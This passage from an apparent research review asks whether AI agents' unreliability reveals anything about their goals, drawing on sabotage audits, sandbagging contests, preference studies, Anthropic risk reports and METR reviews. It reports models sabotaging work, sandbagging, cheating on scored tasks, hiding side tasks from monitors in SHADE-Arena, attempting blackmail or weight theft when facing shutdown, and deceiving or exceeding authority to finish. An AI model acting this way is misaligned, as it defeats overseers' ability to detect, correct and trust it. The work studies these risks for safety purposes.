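In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether planted goals can be detected from a model's abilities. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to hide it, and used two other versions as harmless comparisons. They found no significant differences among the five on GPQA and other capability tests, so a developer with only those scores could not have picked out the saboteurs.

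An audit exposed the saboteurs, but only because a person took part. An AI auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts of simulated situations, with scores and summaries. A researcher who does the same job for Anthropic's real releases had two hours to study this material and identified all five models correctly. The AI auditor's summaries and average scores exposed only one saboteur.

The two saboteurs that it missed had average misbehaviour scores no higher than those of the harmless models. The harmless models also misbehaved, in scattered and erratic ways, and across thousands of transcripts this seems to have masked the sabotage. The researcher found it by reading the worst transcripts, where the saboteurs did things that a mistake couldn't explain or stated what they were trying to do. As with the accounting agent whose errors kept favouring one supplier, the nature of the errors was much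 more informative than their total number.

All three saboteurs would have been easier to spot by their scores in real use, because the harmless models in this experiment misbehaved more than the released version of Sonnet 4.5. But Treutlein and colleagues also made the task easier by using models that sabotaged openly. They expect it to be much harder to catch a model whose sabotage looks like honest mistakes. Auditors might then learn nothing from single transcripts and have to compare the model's average performance on different tasks.

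*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a contest in which one team had to work out which of another team's models were underperforming on purpose. To win, the team had to assign at least a 90% probability of sandbagging to every model that was sandbagging and no more than 50% to any that wasn't. Sheshadri and colleagues report that studying only what the models wrote wasn't enough to identify the sandbaggers. This makes it harder for a developer to draw conclusions from poor performance, because people looking for deliberate failure had trouble telling it from ordinary failure.

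### How hard it is to create a coherent misaligned goal

Researchers planted these goals deliberately, and Anthropic's experience of doing so gives some reason to think that ordinary training seldom produces similar ones. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for its model Claude Opus 4.6 focuses mainly on coherent misaligned goals, meaning unwanted goals that a model pursues flexibly across many situations. It says that small changes to Anthropic's normal training haven't readily produced such goals.

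The most realistic attempt began with reward hacking. A model learned to cheat on its training tasks and then started to misbehave in other ways, which Anthropic calls natural emergent misalignment. It sometimes behaved unacceptably, but not consistently across settings. Anthropic concluded that the model had a general propensity to misbehave rather than a coherent misaligned goal.

Other models that Anthropic had trained to lie about certain subjects readily admitted it when pressed. To give the model its goal in the auditing game, the researchers resorted to what they call heavy-handed training, and they needed another round of intensive training to stop it from confessing. Sheshadri and colleagues' models also often confessed until they were trained not to.

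This is good evidence about how likely such goals are, and it might persuade a developer who put the chance that a new model has such a goal at 10% to lower it to 2%. But as in the earlier worked example, if models fail at month-long projects equally often whatever their goals are, seeing the new model fail at such a project would leave the estimate at 2%.

Inconsistent misbehaviour can be evidence about a model's goals. The researchers observed the reward-hacking model in several settings, and a model with one firm bad goal would probably have pursued it in more of them. Its inconsistency is therefore evidence that it had no such goal. The thesis that incoherence reveals nothing about goals has to allow for cases like this. A developer who knows only that an agent can't finish long projects doesn't have this evidence.

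Inconsistent misbehaviour can have a pattern. The saboteur models in Treutlein and colleagues' experiments did most of their damage in work connected to Anthropic and in some other coding tasks, and behaved much like the harmless models elsewhere. Someone who didn't know what triggered the sabotage might have called them erratic. This is context-dependent misalignment, unwanted behaviour that appears only in a narrow set of situations, so inconsistency across situations doesn't rule it out.

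This evidence may also weaken over time. Anthropic mostly did the studies with models from Claude Haiku 3.5 to Claude Sonnet 4, and acknowledges that Opus 4.6 is more capable and coherent. If the earlier models misbehaved inconsistently partly because they did everything inconsistently, more coherent models might misbehave more consistently. The studies also involved small departures from Anthropic's training at the time, and that training avoided very long tasks that might reward a model for seeking power. They are much weaker evidence about training that includes such tasks.

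### Do larger models have more consistent preferences?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found that more intelligent language models had more coherent preferences, whereas Sohl-Dickstein expected more intelligent systems to be less coherent. They asked 23 models to choose between two possible outcomes at a time, from a set of 500 that included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders to cancel out any habit of picking the first option.

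One test of consistency is whether a model's preferences are circular, meaning that it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A model that chose at random would have circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. For the largest models, the rate was below 1%.

The researchers also tried to give every outcome a score, or utility, that would predict a model's choices. They allowed for some randomness by letting the utility of each outcome x vary around an average μ(x) with variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is then:

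P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between the two averages into a probability. The scores predicted the choices of larger models better. When the researchers asked open questions instead, the largest models gave the answer with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

Larger models' preferences were better in some ways and worse in others. The models were more opposed to AI systems gaining power through force, but also more opposed to having their own values changed. No one could have predicted either result just from knowing that the models' preferences had become more consistent.

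Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, doubt that the preferences are so coherent. They point out that it's easy to find scores that fit a fixed set of choices, and that a model with real values should also apply them to new cases. For instance, a model that would choose a modest improvement in public health over a new museum should also choose a large improvement in public health over the same museum.

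To test this, they wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 unrelated statements. A model passed a comparison if its chance of choosing the outcome never fell as the outcome got better. The 16 model configurations passed 59.5% of the time on average. Three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did not improve steadily with size.

| Version of GPT-5.4 | Passed with reasoning off | Passed with reasoning on |
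| --- | --- | --- |
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Letting the models reason first helped at every size. This fits Hägele and colleagues' finding that a larger reasoning budget usually made errors slightly less scattered.

The test is strict, as Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge. A model fails if its chance of choosing the outcome drops from 50% to 48% at a single step, even if it rises at every other step. The test is also lenient in that a model passes if it rejects all seven versions every time. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on had the highest pass rate, 80.1%, but its choices changed unusually little as the outcomes improved, and it had the smallest share of comparisons with a reliable upward trend. Some of its apparent consistency may therefore be indifference to how good the outcome was. These results weaken the claim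 that models have well-ordered values, but they don't settle whether consistency grows with capability.

The models in both studies only had to say what they preferred. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models start work on whatever task they chose. More capable models again had fewer circular preferences, and their preferences were stronger. Some of the models' preferences, such as a dislike of real estate tasks, have no obvious source in training.

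In one experiment, models chose between a short and a long version of the same task. They picked the short version more often when the task was tedious, such as alphabetizing words, than when it was creative, and the difference was larger in more capable models. A developer who saw a model stop a long, dull job early could easily mistake this for a lack of ability.

### Whether preferences affect how hard a model works

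A consistent preference matters for safety only if the model acts on it. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first fitted scores to the preferences of seven models, and these scores predicted 94% of the choices not used to fit them. They then gave the models writing tasks, such as essays and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won a competition. The model ranked this outcome highly for some entries and low for others. A panel of AI judges compared the entries without knowing which outcome was attached to each.

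The entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Simply urging the models to make an effort produced entries that won 76.8% of the time, so the models could have done better for the outcomes they preferred. A model can therefore rank outcomes consistently without working harder for the ones it prefers, at least when it writes a single piece of text.

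But one of Zhou and Ackerman's results suggests that goals can affect performance. When success would benefit a clearly harmful cause, the models wrote worse entries, which won only 40.5% of the time against entries written with no cause attached. The researchers had already removed outright refusals, and they say the result looks like sandbagging. *Value Leakage* (2026) describes something similar in agents, whose persistence at a task that earned a donation depended on who would receive the money. Persistence is a large part of long-horizon coherence, so an agent that gives up early might be showing a preference.

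These experiments suggest that a better way to look for goals in an agent's failures is to keep the task the same and change who benefits. An agent that completes 5% of its projects for every client shows no sign of favouring any of them, but one that completes 5% for one client and 2% for another may have a reason to let the second one down.

For an unreliable agent, though, this would take many trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 5% to 2% by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need nearly 600 attempts per client. If the agent normally succeeded 80% of the time, they would need fewer than 20 per client to detect a proportionally equal drop, to 32%.

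### Losing sight of an assigned goal

An agent can also drift from its assigned goal over a long task. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, lists this among the typical failures of AI agents, along with losing track of earlier decisions and declaring a job done when it's half finished. It defines coherence partly as the absence of such drift.

An agent could drift from its instructions because it has forgotten them or because something else attracts it more. Suppose a library tells an agent to buy the books that people will borrow most, and after a few weeks the agent is mostly buying whatever is cheapest. The library could run a second copy with the opposite instruction, to spend as little as possible. If the second copy drifts towards popular books, the agent seems to forget any goal it is given. If it keeps buying cheap books for months,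 the agent probably leans towards saving money, and the first copy's drift was a sign of that leaning.

Forgetting an instruction is also different from losing a tendency learned in training. The library's instruction is in the text the agent is working from, and can disappear when the scaffold shortens that text to make room. A tendency learned in training is in the agent's weights, so it remains after the instruction has gone. The CoinRun agent was a simple network that responded to what was on the screen and had no memory to store a goal in, yet it went right in level after level. An agent without a memory would struggle to carry out a secret plan with many steps, but it could still make the same harmful choice whenever the opportunity came up.

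## Safety assessments that rested on short task horizons

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., October 2025) cites Claude Opus 4's trouble with long tasks as one reason to think the risk of sabotage is very low. Sabotage here means harmful actions that the model takes on its own initiative and that contribute to a later catastrophe. The report describes itself as practice for a case that Anthropic's policy will require once its models pass a capability threshold that Opus 4 hadn't reached. It uses the term "risk report" rather than "safety case" because it estimates the risk without arguing that the risk falls below a level set in advance.

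Anthropic relied on three general claims about the model:

1. Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially ones that need more than tens of minutes of autonomous action.
2. On complex tasks it can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when someone tells it to.
3. It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that are stable across interactions, though it may still do clearly wrong things in rare, isolated contexts.

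Anthropic didn't infer the third claim from the first, and gathered separate evidence about the model's goals.

### The evidence for each claim

Opus 4 often made clear errors on longer tasks, even in small software projects, where Anthropic had tried hardest to bring out its abilities. It sometimes got two-digit sums wrong, called functions that don't exist and tried to receive payments at made-up account numbers. Anthropic notes that these errors don't fit any objective the model might have. A thief and an honest bookkeeper would both want the account number to be real, so such errors are about equally likely whatever the model's goals are.

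Anthropic also considered whether Opus 4 was only pretending to be unreliable. It thought this very unlikely, because it had trained the model hard for reliability and earlier models had improved gradually. It added that unreliability limited how widely Anthropic used the model, so pretending would serve few strategic ends. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) disputes this last point, since a misaligned model might gain from looking weak while it waited for a better opportunity. METR still agreed with the first claim. It thought a very expensive scaffold, such as one that takes a vote among 1,000 attempts, might make Opus 4 reliable at many hour-long software tasks, but that the model would still fall far short of what sabotage requires.

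For the second claim, Anthropic used a test called SHADE-Arena, in which a model does an ordinary job while trying to complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. When Opus 4 was allowed to reason in writing first, it was completely unable to keep the side task out of that reasoning. In another test, Opus 4 had to sabotage its work rarely enough to escape spot checks but often enough to succeed at least once, and it did extremely poorly in the conditions most like real use. Anthropic thought better prompting might noticeably improve these results.

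METR only "mostly" agreed with this claim. A model that can't hide a complicated plan may still be able to hide a motive, because it might never write the motive down. METR called this "instinctual" misaligned reasoning and thought training could produce it. METR considered this unlikely in Opus 4, but the model's clumsiness in SHADE-Arena doesn't show that it would be equally clumsy at leaving a motive unstated.

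The evidence for the third claim came from an alignment audit and from monitoring how the model was used. The audit included well over a dozen kinds of behavioural test and hundreds of hours of human interaction with the model. Anthropic found no coherent hidden goals, but it did find that Opus 4 sometimes attempted blackmail, or tried to steal its own weights, in extreme simulated situations where it faced shutdown and had no ethical way to prevent it. The model preferred ethical means when it had them, and nearly always described openly what it was doing. Nobody could have learned any of this from the model's failures at long programming tasks.

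According to Anthropic's account of training Opus 4, the earliest versions were frequently incoherent, meaning their behaviour varied a lot from one conversation to the next, and they often played characters with undesirable goals. The finished model was much more stable and rarely played such characters. Coherence and good behaviour improved together in this case, so anyone who took incoherence as a sign of harmless goals would have preferred the worse-behaved versions.

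Anthropic also found that when the finished model behaved very badly, it often did so incompetently. Its behaviour was cartoonish, and in extreme cases it added stage directions to its dialogue. How well the model performed was therefore linked to what it was trying to do, but a clumsy performance was, if anything, slightly more likely to come from a model with a bad aim in that conversation.

METR's reservations about the third claim concerned the audit. Anthropic took some confidence from exercises in which auditors found goals that researchers had planted, but METR replied that the planted behaviours were broad, common and easily triggered, so finding them is weak evidence that auditors would catch a rare or sophisticated form of misalignment. METR also worried that, by training against the reward hacks it caught, Anthropic might have taught Opus 4 to be careful about revealing them. It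 wanted Anthropic to take this possibility more seriously, though it thought the model's limited capabilities made it much less likely.

### Harm that takes only one action

Anthropic says its evidence gives strong reassurance about harms that would require an AI to act reliably for a long time without being detected, but less about harms that could result from one-off actions. It examined nine routes by which sabotage might contribute to a catastrophe, and judged how many harmful actions each would need, how difficult those actions would be, and what obstacles they would face. Five of the nine routes show this difference between sustained and one-off actions.

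| Route | Harmful actions needed | Difficulty | Reassurance from the model's lack of propensity | Reassurance from monitoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deliberately doing safety research badly, in many small ways | Many | Low | Strong | Weak |
| Sabotaging a few important safety experiments | Few | High | Moderate | Moderate |
| Copying its weights to an outside server and operating from there | Few | High | Moderate | Strong |
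| Running an unauthorised copy of itself inside Anthropic | A moderate number | High | Moderate | Weak |
| Leaking confidential information | Few | Low | Moderate | Weak |

An agent with access to a confidential document could leak it without being coherent or having a lasting goal. Posting it online takes a single step, and one strange conversation might be enough to prompt the agent to do it. Anthropic considered this the least well mitigated of the nine routes, though also the furthest from direct catastrophic harm. It thought early attempts would probably fail visibly, because agents often struggle with unfamiliar tools, but found this only weakly reassuring.

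Anthropic tested directly whether Opus 4 would leak information. In 11 scenarios, each run ten times, the model found documents that seemed to expose severe wrongdoing at a fictional AI company. It never leaked anything. That's encouraging, but even if the 110 runs were independent, a model that leaked in 2.7% of runs would still have a one in 20 chance of leaking in none of them. A company that runs an agent thousands of times a day would want evidence that the rate is much lower.

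Doing research badly on purpose takes many harmful actions, but each is easy. The model could write a buggy program or pursue an unpromising idea without remembering what it had done the day before. Its accidental mistakes might also hide the deliberate ones. Anthropic relied mainly on the third claim here, since a model without stable bad goals wouldn't sabotage research often enough to matter. People were also still closely involved in the work, and Anthropic estimated that selective underperformance was unlikely to more than triple the time a given experiment took.

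Incoherence is a better defence against the third route in the table, in which the model copies its weights to an outside server. The model would have to plan the theft, find money for computing power and avoid suspicion for a long time. But Anthropic's tests of goals found behaviour that a test of reliability would have missed. Opus 4 didn't try to escape on its own initiative, even when the researchers made success look easy. However, once a simulated escape was complete and the model was running with new instructions, it was very likely to pursue whatever goals those instructions set. It didn't seem to regard operating without authorisation as a problem. Somebody else could therefore supply the lasting goal in a text file, and the model would need only the ability to pursue it.

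### METR's margins for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR put more weight on time horizons in its own assessments of OpenAI's models. In the summer of 2025, it tested GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. It concluded that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to pose risks through AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold, or through "rogue replication", in which AI systems acquire and keep the resources they need to run independently of people, and evade shutdown. By "incremental", METR meant an improvement no larger than the one from OpenAI's earlier model o3 to GPT-5.

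In November 2025, METR applied the same approach to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model for programming. Its horizon was about 2 hours and 42 minutes, with a plausible range from 75 minutes to 5 hours and 50 minutes. METR then worked out how capable OpenAI's models might become over the next six months:

1. It repeatedly resampled its data to get many plausible estimates of the model's horizon and of the growth in OpenAI's horizons over the years.
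2. It assumed that OpenAI might have had an equally capable model in private 60 days earlier, and started each projection from there.
3. It took the 97.5th percentile of the projections as a worst case.

This projection gave a horizon of 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought most other projection methods would give less than 20 hours, and that even 20 hours was less than either threat required.

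The argument for this margin rested partly on the difference between succeeding half the time and succeeding reliably. An agent with a 20-hour horizon would still fail more than half of its attempts at longer projects, such as recreating an old video game by playing it. If people have to review and correct an agent's code, they will probably spend more than 10% of the time they would have needed to write it themselves, at least in some areas, which makes a tenfold speed-up impossible there. For rogue replication, the agent would also have to deal with police and fraud investigators, and METR had found that agents did much worse at messy real-world work than on its tests.

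METR had few tasks longer than 20 hours to check this with. It gave versions of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max five attempts at each of two such tasks (a program for planning when and where to stargaze, and a text-based adventure game), and every attempt failed. But five failures at a task are weak evidence that a model can't do it, because a model that succeeds 45% of the time has about a one in 20 chance of failing five times in a row.

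These assessments contain much less about motives. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that an AI system's review of GPT-5's written reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about the model. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR states that it didn't assess alignment. It also left out sabotage of AI companies in general, which it had covered for GPT-5, because a convincing assessment might need much deeper collaboration with the developer.

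METR ran the newer model 30 times through three simulated situations in which it could commit blackmail, leak information or let someone die. The model never took the harmful action. METR also looked for signs of sandbagging in 81 transcripts and found none, but it called this evidence weak. It relied on OpenAI's statement, which it didn't verify, that training hadn't directly pushed the model to hide misaligned reasoning.

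A measure of ability can also reflect a model's propensities. METR reviewed 385 attempts by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and found 14 in which the model had cheated, for instance by exploiting a flaw in how a task was scored. METR counted these as failures; if it had counted them as successes, the horizon would have been about 3 hours and 48 minutes. It had good reason to disqualify them, since the model hadn't done the work. But part of the model's shortfall on long tasks came from choosing to cheat, and someone who saw only the final figure would have attributed the whole shortfall to a lack of skill.

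### How small gains in reliability lengthen the horizon

The time horizon can grow quickly because small improvements on each step compound, as in the earlier example of the 690-step plan. In general, if each step succeeds independently with probability p and one failure ruins the task, the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.5 gives the number of steps that an agent completes half the time:

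H = ln 0.5 / ln p

Sinha and colleagues set out this relationship in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025).

| Chance of getting each step right | 50% horizon |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | 7 steps |
| 99% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps |

Improving a model's accuracy on single steps from 99% to 99.9% multiplies its horizon on long tasks by ten. That is more than the roughly sevenfold gap between GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 2 hours and 42 minutes and METR's 20-hour bound. On a test of single steps, the same improvement adds only nine correct answers in every 1,000, so a developer might reasonably think that progress had almost stopped.

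The formula also shows why an agent can remain unable to do tasks that require high reliability. The number of steps an agent completes with probability s is ln s / ln p, so the 99% horizon is about one sixty-ninth of the 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have a 99% horizon of about 23 minutes. A saboteur that could accept only a 1% chance of making a mistake that exposed it would have to keep its plans very short.

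The formula implies that a model's 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon, but METR's measurements differ from this. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 80% horizon was 30 minutes, less than a fifth of its 50% horizon. One likely reason is that agents lack the knowledge for some tasks and fail them every time, however carefully they take each step. The formula is better for understanding why horizons can suddenly lengthen than for predicting a particular model's results.

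### How long the margins lasted

If the horizon doubles every d months, it takes d × log₂(20/h) months to grow from h hours to 20 hours. The table applies this formula to METR's best estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and to the top of METR's plausible range.

| Horizon in November 2025 | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 3.6 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 hours 42 minutes | 20 months | 12 months | 10 months |
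| 5 hours 50 minutes | 12 months | 7 months | 6 months |

The same test result could therefore provide six to 20 months of assurance, or less if the developer already had a better unreleased model. METR was right to limit its conclusion to six months and to warn that breakthroughs could disrupt the trend.

In practice, task horizons grew fast. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, found that the doubling time had shortened from its long-run average of about seven months to 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that horizons were doubling about every 110 days and had reached up to 27 hours for public models, ten times the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a year earlier.

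The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sets of tasks. METR's original estimates used tasks that mostly took people eight hours or less (METR, 2026), while the 27-hour figure comes from new, harder tasks with checkable answers. METR had to replace the original tasks because models were failing fewer and fewer of them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) described this problem in March, when Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours.

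Those 12 hours were already close to the 13 hours and 25 minutes that METR had calculated as a worst case for April. METR's projection was for OpenAI's models and Opus 4.6 is Anthropic's, so this doesn't refute the projection. But the range for Opus 4.6 extended to more than 60 hours, so a developer making an inability argument could no longer have shown that the model was below 20 hours, even if it was.

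The horizons are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis, but that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a shift that large would move the date when a model crosses any given threshold by more than four months.

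Equal multiples of the time horizon may not represent equal progress, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that those taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A developer who extrapolated from the easier range could have overestimated how quickly later progress would come. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of human time, so the easier range doesn't account for the tenfold growth since GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

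A different objection is that the tests make agents look more capable than they are. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons inferred from METR's chart with figures OpenAI and Google have published about their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons are 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. If real sabotage is more like messy real work than like a test, agents may stay too incoherent to carry it out for much longer than METR's trend suggests. That would help a developer who based the safety argument on measurements of real work, but the argument would still be about ability.

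Anthropic dealt with the problem of expiry by listing findings that would cast doubt on its report. They included a gain in reasoning ability equal to three months of progress at the early-2025 rate, and a new method that halved the model's failure rate on any of the sabotage tests. Nearly every newly trained model would also need an audit of its own. Anthropic judged that the report covered Claude Opus 4.1, a close relative of Opus 4, but not Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5. Both of those were already on the market when Anthropic finished the report, so it was out of date for the company's newest models on the day it appeared. (METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's later report on Opus 4.6.)

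METR changed its approach as the margins shrank. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), it studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and asked whether agents would attempt harmful actions as well as whether they could succeed. According to METR's *Progress Report March* (2026), agents inside these companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR also found that the agents couldn't have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company seriously tried to shut it down.

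This is compatible with METR's earlier forecast, because a few unauthorised agents on a company's computers are much less dangerous than AI that can survive independently in the outside world. But METR could no longer rule out the smaller threat on the grounds that agents were incapable of it, so the agents' motives mattered. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish, or to seem to have finished. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. METR could not have predicted from time horizons which of these two kinds of behaviour to expect.

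### What the extra time is worth

Developers still have good reasons to make inability arguments, and one is that outsiders can check them. Anyone can refute a claim of inability by getting the model to do the task once, but even thousands of good conversations would not prove that a model has no dangerous goals. METR, for example, had run its own tests of Opus 4 and could agree outright with Anthropic's claim about reliability, but it had reservations about the claims on concealment and goals.

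The other reason is that while models are too weak to do much damage, researchers have time to learn how to test goals and can make mistakes without disastrous consequences. In an example from Anthropic's report, Anthropic first told METR that its training had put a negligible amount of pressure on what its models wrote in their reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and that it probably discouraged models from revealing harmful information. Anthropic had already begun to move away from this kind of training in newer models, and the work with METR sped up some of the changes. It was much better to discover this with a model that struggled to keep a secret than with a more capable one.

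Researchers have also used the time to build tests for sabotage. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations in which a model works as a research assistant inside a leading AI company and has chances to sabotage safety research. The researchers tested four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and studied whether the models could tell a test from real use. The results give direct evidence about what a model does when it is capable of sabotage, which a time horizon does not measure.

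However, relying on an inability argument doesn't ensure that anyone does this work. A developer can use the same months to train a more coherent model, and a reassuring report may make that easier to justify. Anthropic's list of possible improvements included a test like the one suggested earlier for agents that fail at long tasks. The developer would give a model the same work under two descriptions, one of which says the results will help restrict the model or its successors, and check whether it does worse under that description. Anthropic tried small versions with Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, but by October 2025 it hadn't made the test sensitive enough to detect subtle underperformance.

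The value of a delay therefore depends on how a developer would use it. If a reliable test of goals is 18 months away, a ten-month margin isn't enough unless the developer speeds up the research or slows down model development. Work on today's models is still worthwhile because the methods can carry over to later models, even though the results can't. But this work may get harder, as Anthropic expected relatively near-future models to be capable of deliberately subverting many of the tests it had used on Opus 4.

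## Unreliability used as a reason to trust tests of goals

If unreliable systems can't hide their goals, as the objection claims, then a model's clumsiness is a reason to believe an audit that found no bad goal. In the same way, a bad liar's denial of theft is easier to believe than a good liar's, even though being a bad liar is no evidence of honesty.

Anthropic has relied more heavily on this argument as its models have improved. It is better than inferring harmless goals from failed tasks, but its strength depends on how likely an audit would be to expose a bad goal if the model had one, which is hard to measure.

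### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that a new model has a bad goal. An audit would expose a bad goal 90% of the time and wrongly flag 10% of harmless models. Out of 1,000 such models, 50 have a bad goal, and 5 of those pass the audit. Of the 950 harmless models, 855 pass. A clean audit therefore lowers the probability of a bad goal from 5% to about 0.6% (5 in 860).

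If the model were much better at hiding its goals, the audit might expose a bad goal only 15% of the time. About 43 of the 50 models with bad goals would then pass, and a clean result would leave the probability of a bad goal at about 4.7%.

| Chance that the audit exposes a bad goal | Probability of a bad goal after a clean audit |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 2.8% |
| 15% | 4.7% |
| 10% | 5.0% |
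| 0% | 5.5% |

If models with bad goals set off the audit's alarm 10% of the time, as often as harmless models do, the audit gives no information about a model's goals. If they conceal their goals perfectly and never set it off, a clean result is slight evidence of bad goals, because harmless models sometimes cause false alarms.

The audit provides the evidence about goals here, and the model's inability to keep a secret determines only how strong that evidence is. Without an audit, the probability stays at 5% whether or not the model can keep a secret.

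Once there is an audit, though, evidence of unreliability can change the estimate, so the claim that incoherence reveals nothing about goals has an exception. Suppose the developer isn't sure how well the model hides things. It thinks there is an 80% chance that the audit would expose a bad goal 90% of the time, and a 20% chance that it would do so only 15% of the time. A clean audit then leaves a 1.4% chance of a bad goal. About two-thirds of that risk comes from the possibility that the model hides things well, because such a model is more likely to pass the audit with a bad goal. If the developer later learns that the model is bad at hiding things, the probability falls to 0.6%.

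Errors can expose a goal because hiding one is itself a long task. If a model gives itself away in a fraction e of its interactions, and auditors examine n of them, then:

chance of exposure = 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

An audit of 500 interactions has a 90% chance of exposing the model if it slips about once in 220 interactions, and a 15% chance if it slips about once in 3,100. As with time horizons, a small gain in reliability, from 99.5% to 99.97% per interaction, would remove most of the audit's value.

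The formula also assumes that auditors can recognise a slip. If an agent deletes the wrong file, the mistake does not show what its goal was.

### The case for Opus 4.6

In its pilot report on Opus 4, Anthropic treated unreliability at long tasks as a reason in itself to expect little sabotage. For Opus 4.6, in February 2026, it built its case on four claims. The table shows what each claim contributes, with the verdicts from METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).

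| Anthropic's claim | What it contributes | METR's verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models trained by its current methods are relatively unlikely to have dangerous coherent misaligned goals | The starting probability | Mostly agree |
| Its alignment audit found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | The clean audit | Agree |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from the audit | The chance of exposure | Uncertain |
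| Limits on its unwritten reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult under existing safeguards | The chance that an attempt succeeds | Agree |

Limited reliability, previously a separate claim, now supported the claims about concealment and planning. Anthropic wrote that the limits of Opus 4.6's abilities were central to many of its arguments, but usually indirectly, because they made Anthropic confident that an audit or a simple monitoring system would catch bad behaviour. It expected that a handful of clear sabotage attempts would lead it to withdraw the model from important work or watch it much more closely. A saboteur would therefore have to avoid obvious errors, keep its intentions out of its written reasoning and judge correctly how closely people were watching.

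The direct argument, that Opus 4.6 couldn't do enough to be dangerous, was getting harder to make. The model did so well on most of Anthropic's automated tests of research ability that those tests could no longer rule out dangerous abilities. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought better scaffolding and tools could enable the model to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. On one test, a new scaffold let Opus 4.6 make a piece of code run 427 times faster, more than double the speedup it achieved with the standard set-up. Anthropic took this as a sign that the available tools were partly limiting the model.

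Anthropic called Opus 4.6's everyday mistakes "indirect but non-negligible evidence" that the model couldn't have hidden a goal across many tests and large numbers of monitored interactions. The model sometimes got dates wrong, ignored available tools or deleted files by accident, often in programming work, where Anthropic had trained it hard to do well. Anthropic saw no plausible way for such a model to conceal a goal that reliably without extensive training for that purpose, which Anthropic hadn't given it.

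This inference is fairly weak, because a person can be careless with dates and still be good at keeping secrets. But everyday mistakes are harder to fake than results on direct tests of concealment. Anthropic thought Opus 4.6 was unlikely to be sandbagging in maths and programming, because training had pushed it to do well there. Sandbagging was harder to rule out on tests of sabotage ability. Anthropic still considered it unlikely there, but its reason was that models trained this way were unlikely to have bad goals.

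The argument is partly circular. The developer wants to know how well a model would hide a bad goal if it had one, but a model with a bad goal has a motive to do badly on a concealment test. If all such models did badly on purpose, poor results would show only that the model was either harmless or pretending.

The direct results were also less reassuring than before. On SHADE-Arena, Opus 4.6 completed its hidden side task without attracting attention in 18% of attempts when a monitor could read its reasoning, a higher rate than recent models had achieved. Anthropic thought a model no better than this at hiding a real goal would be overwhelmingly likely to get caught.

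### METR's doubts about concealment

METR agreed that the overall risk was very low but not negligible. It also agreed that the audit had found no evidence of dangerous coherent goals, but it was uncertain whether Opus 4.6 could have hidden such goals. In terms of the worked example, METR didn't know whether the chance of exposure was nearer 90% or 15%.

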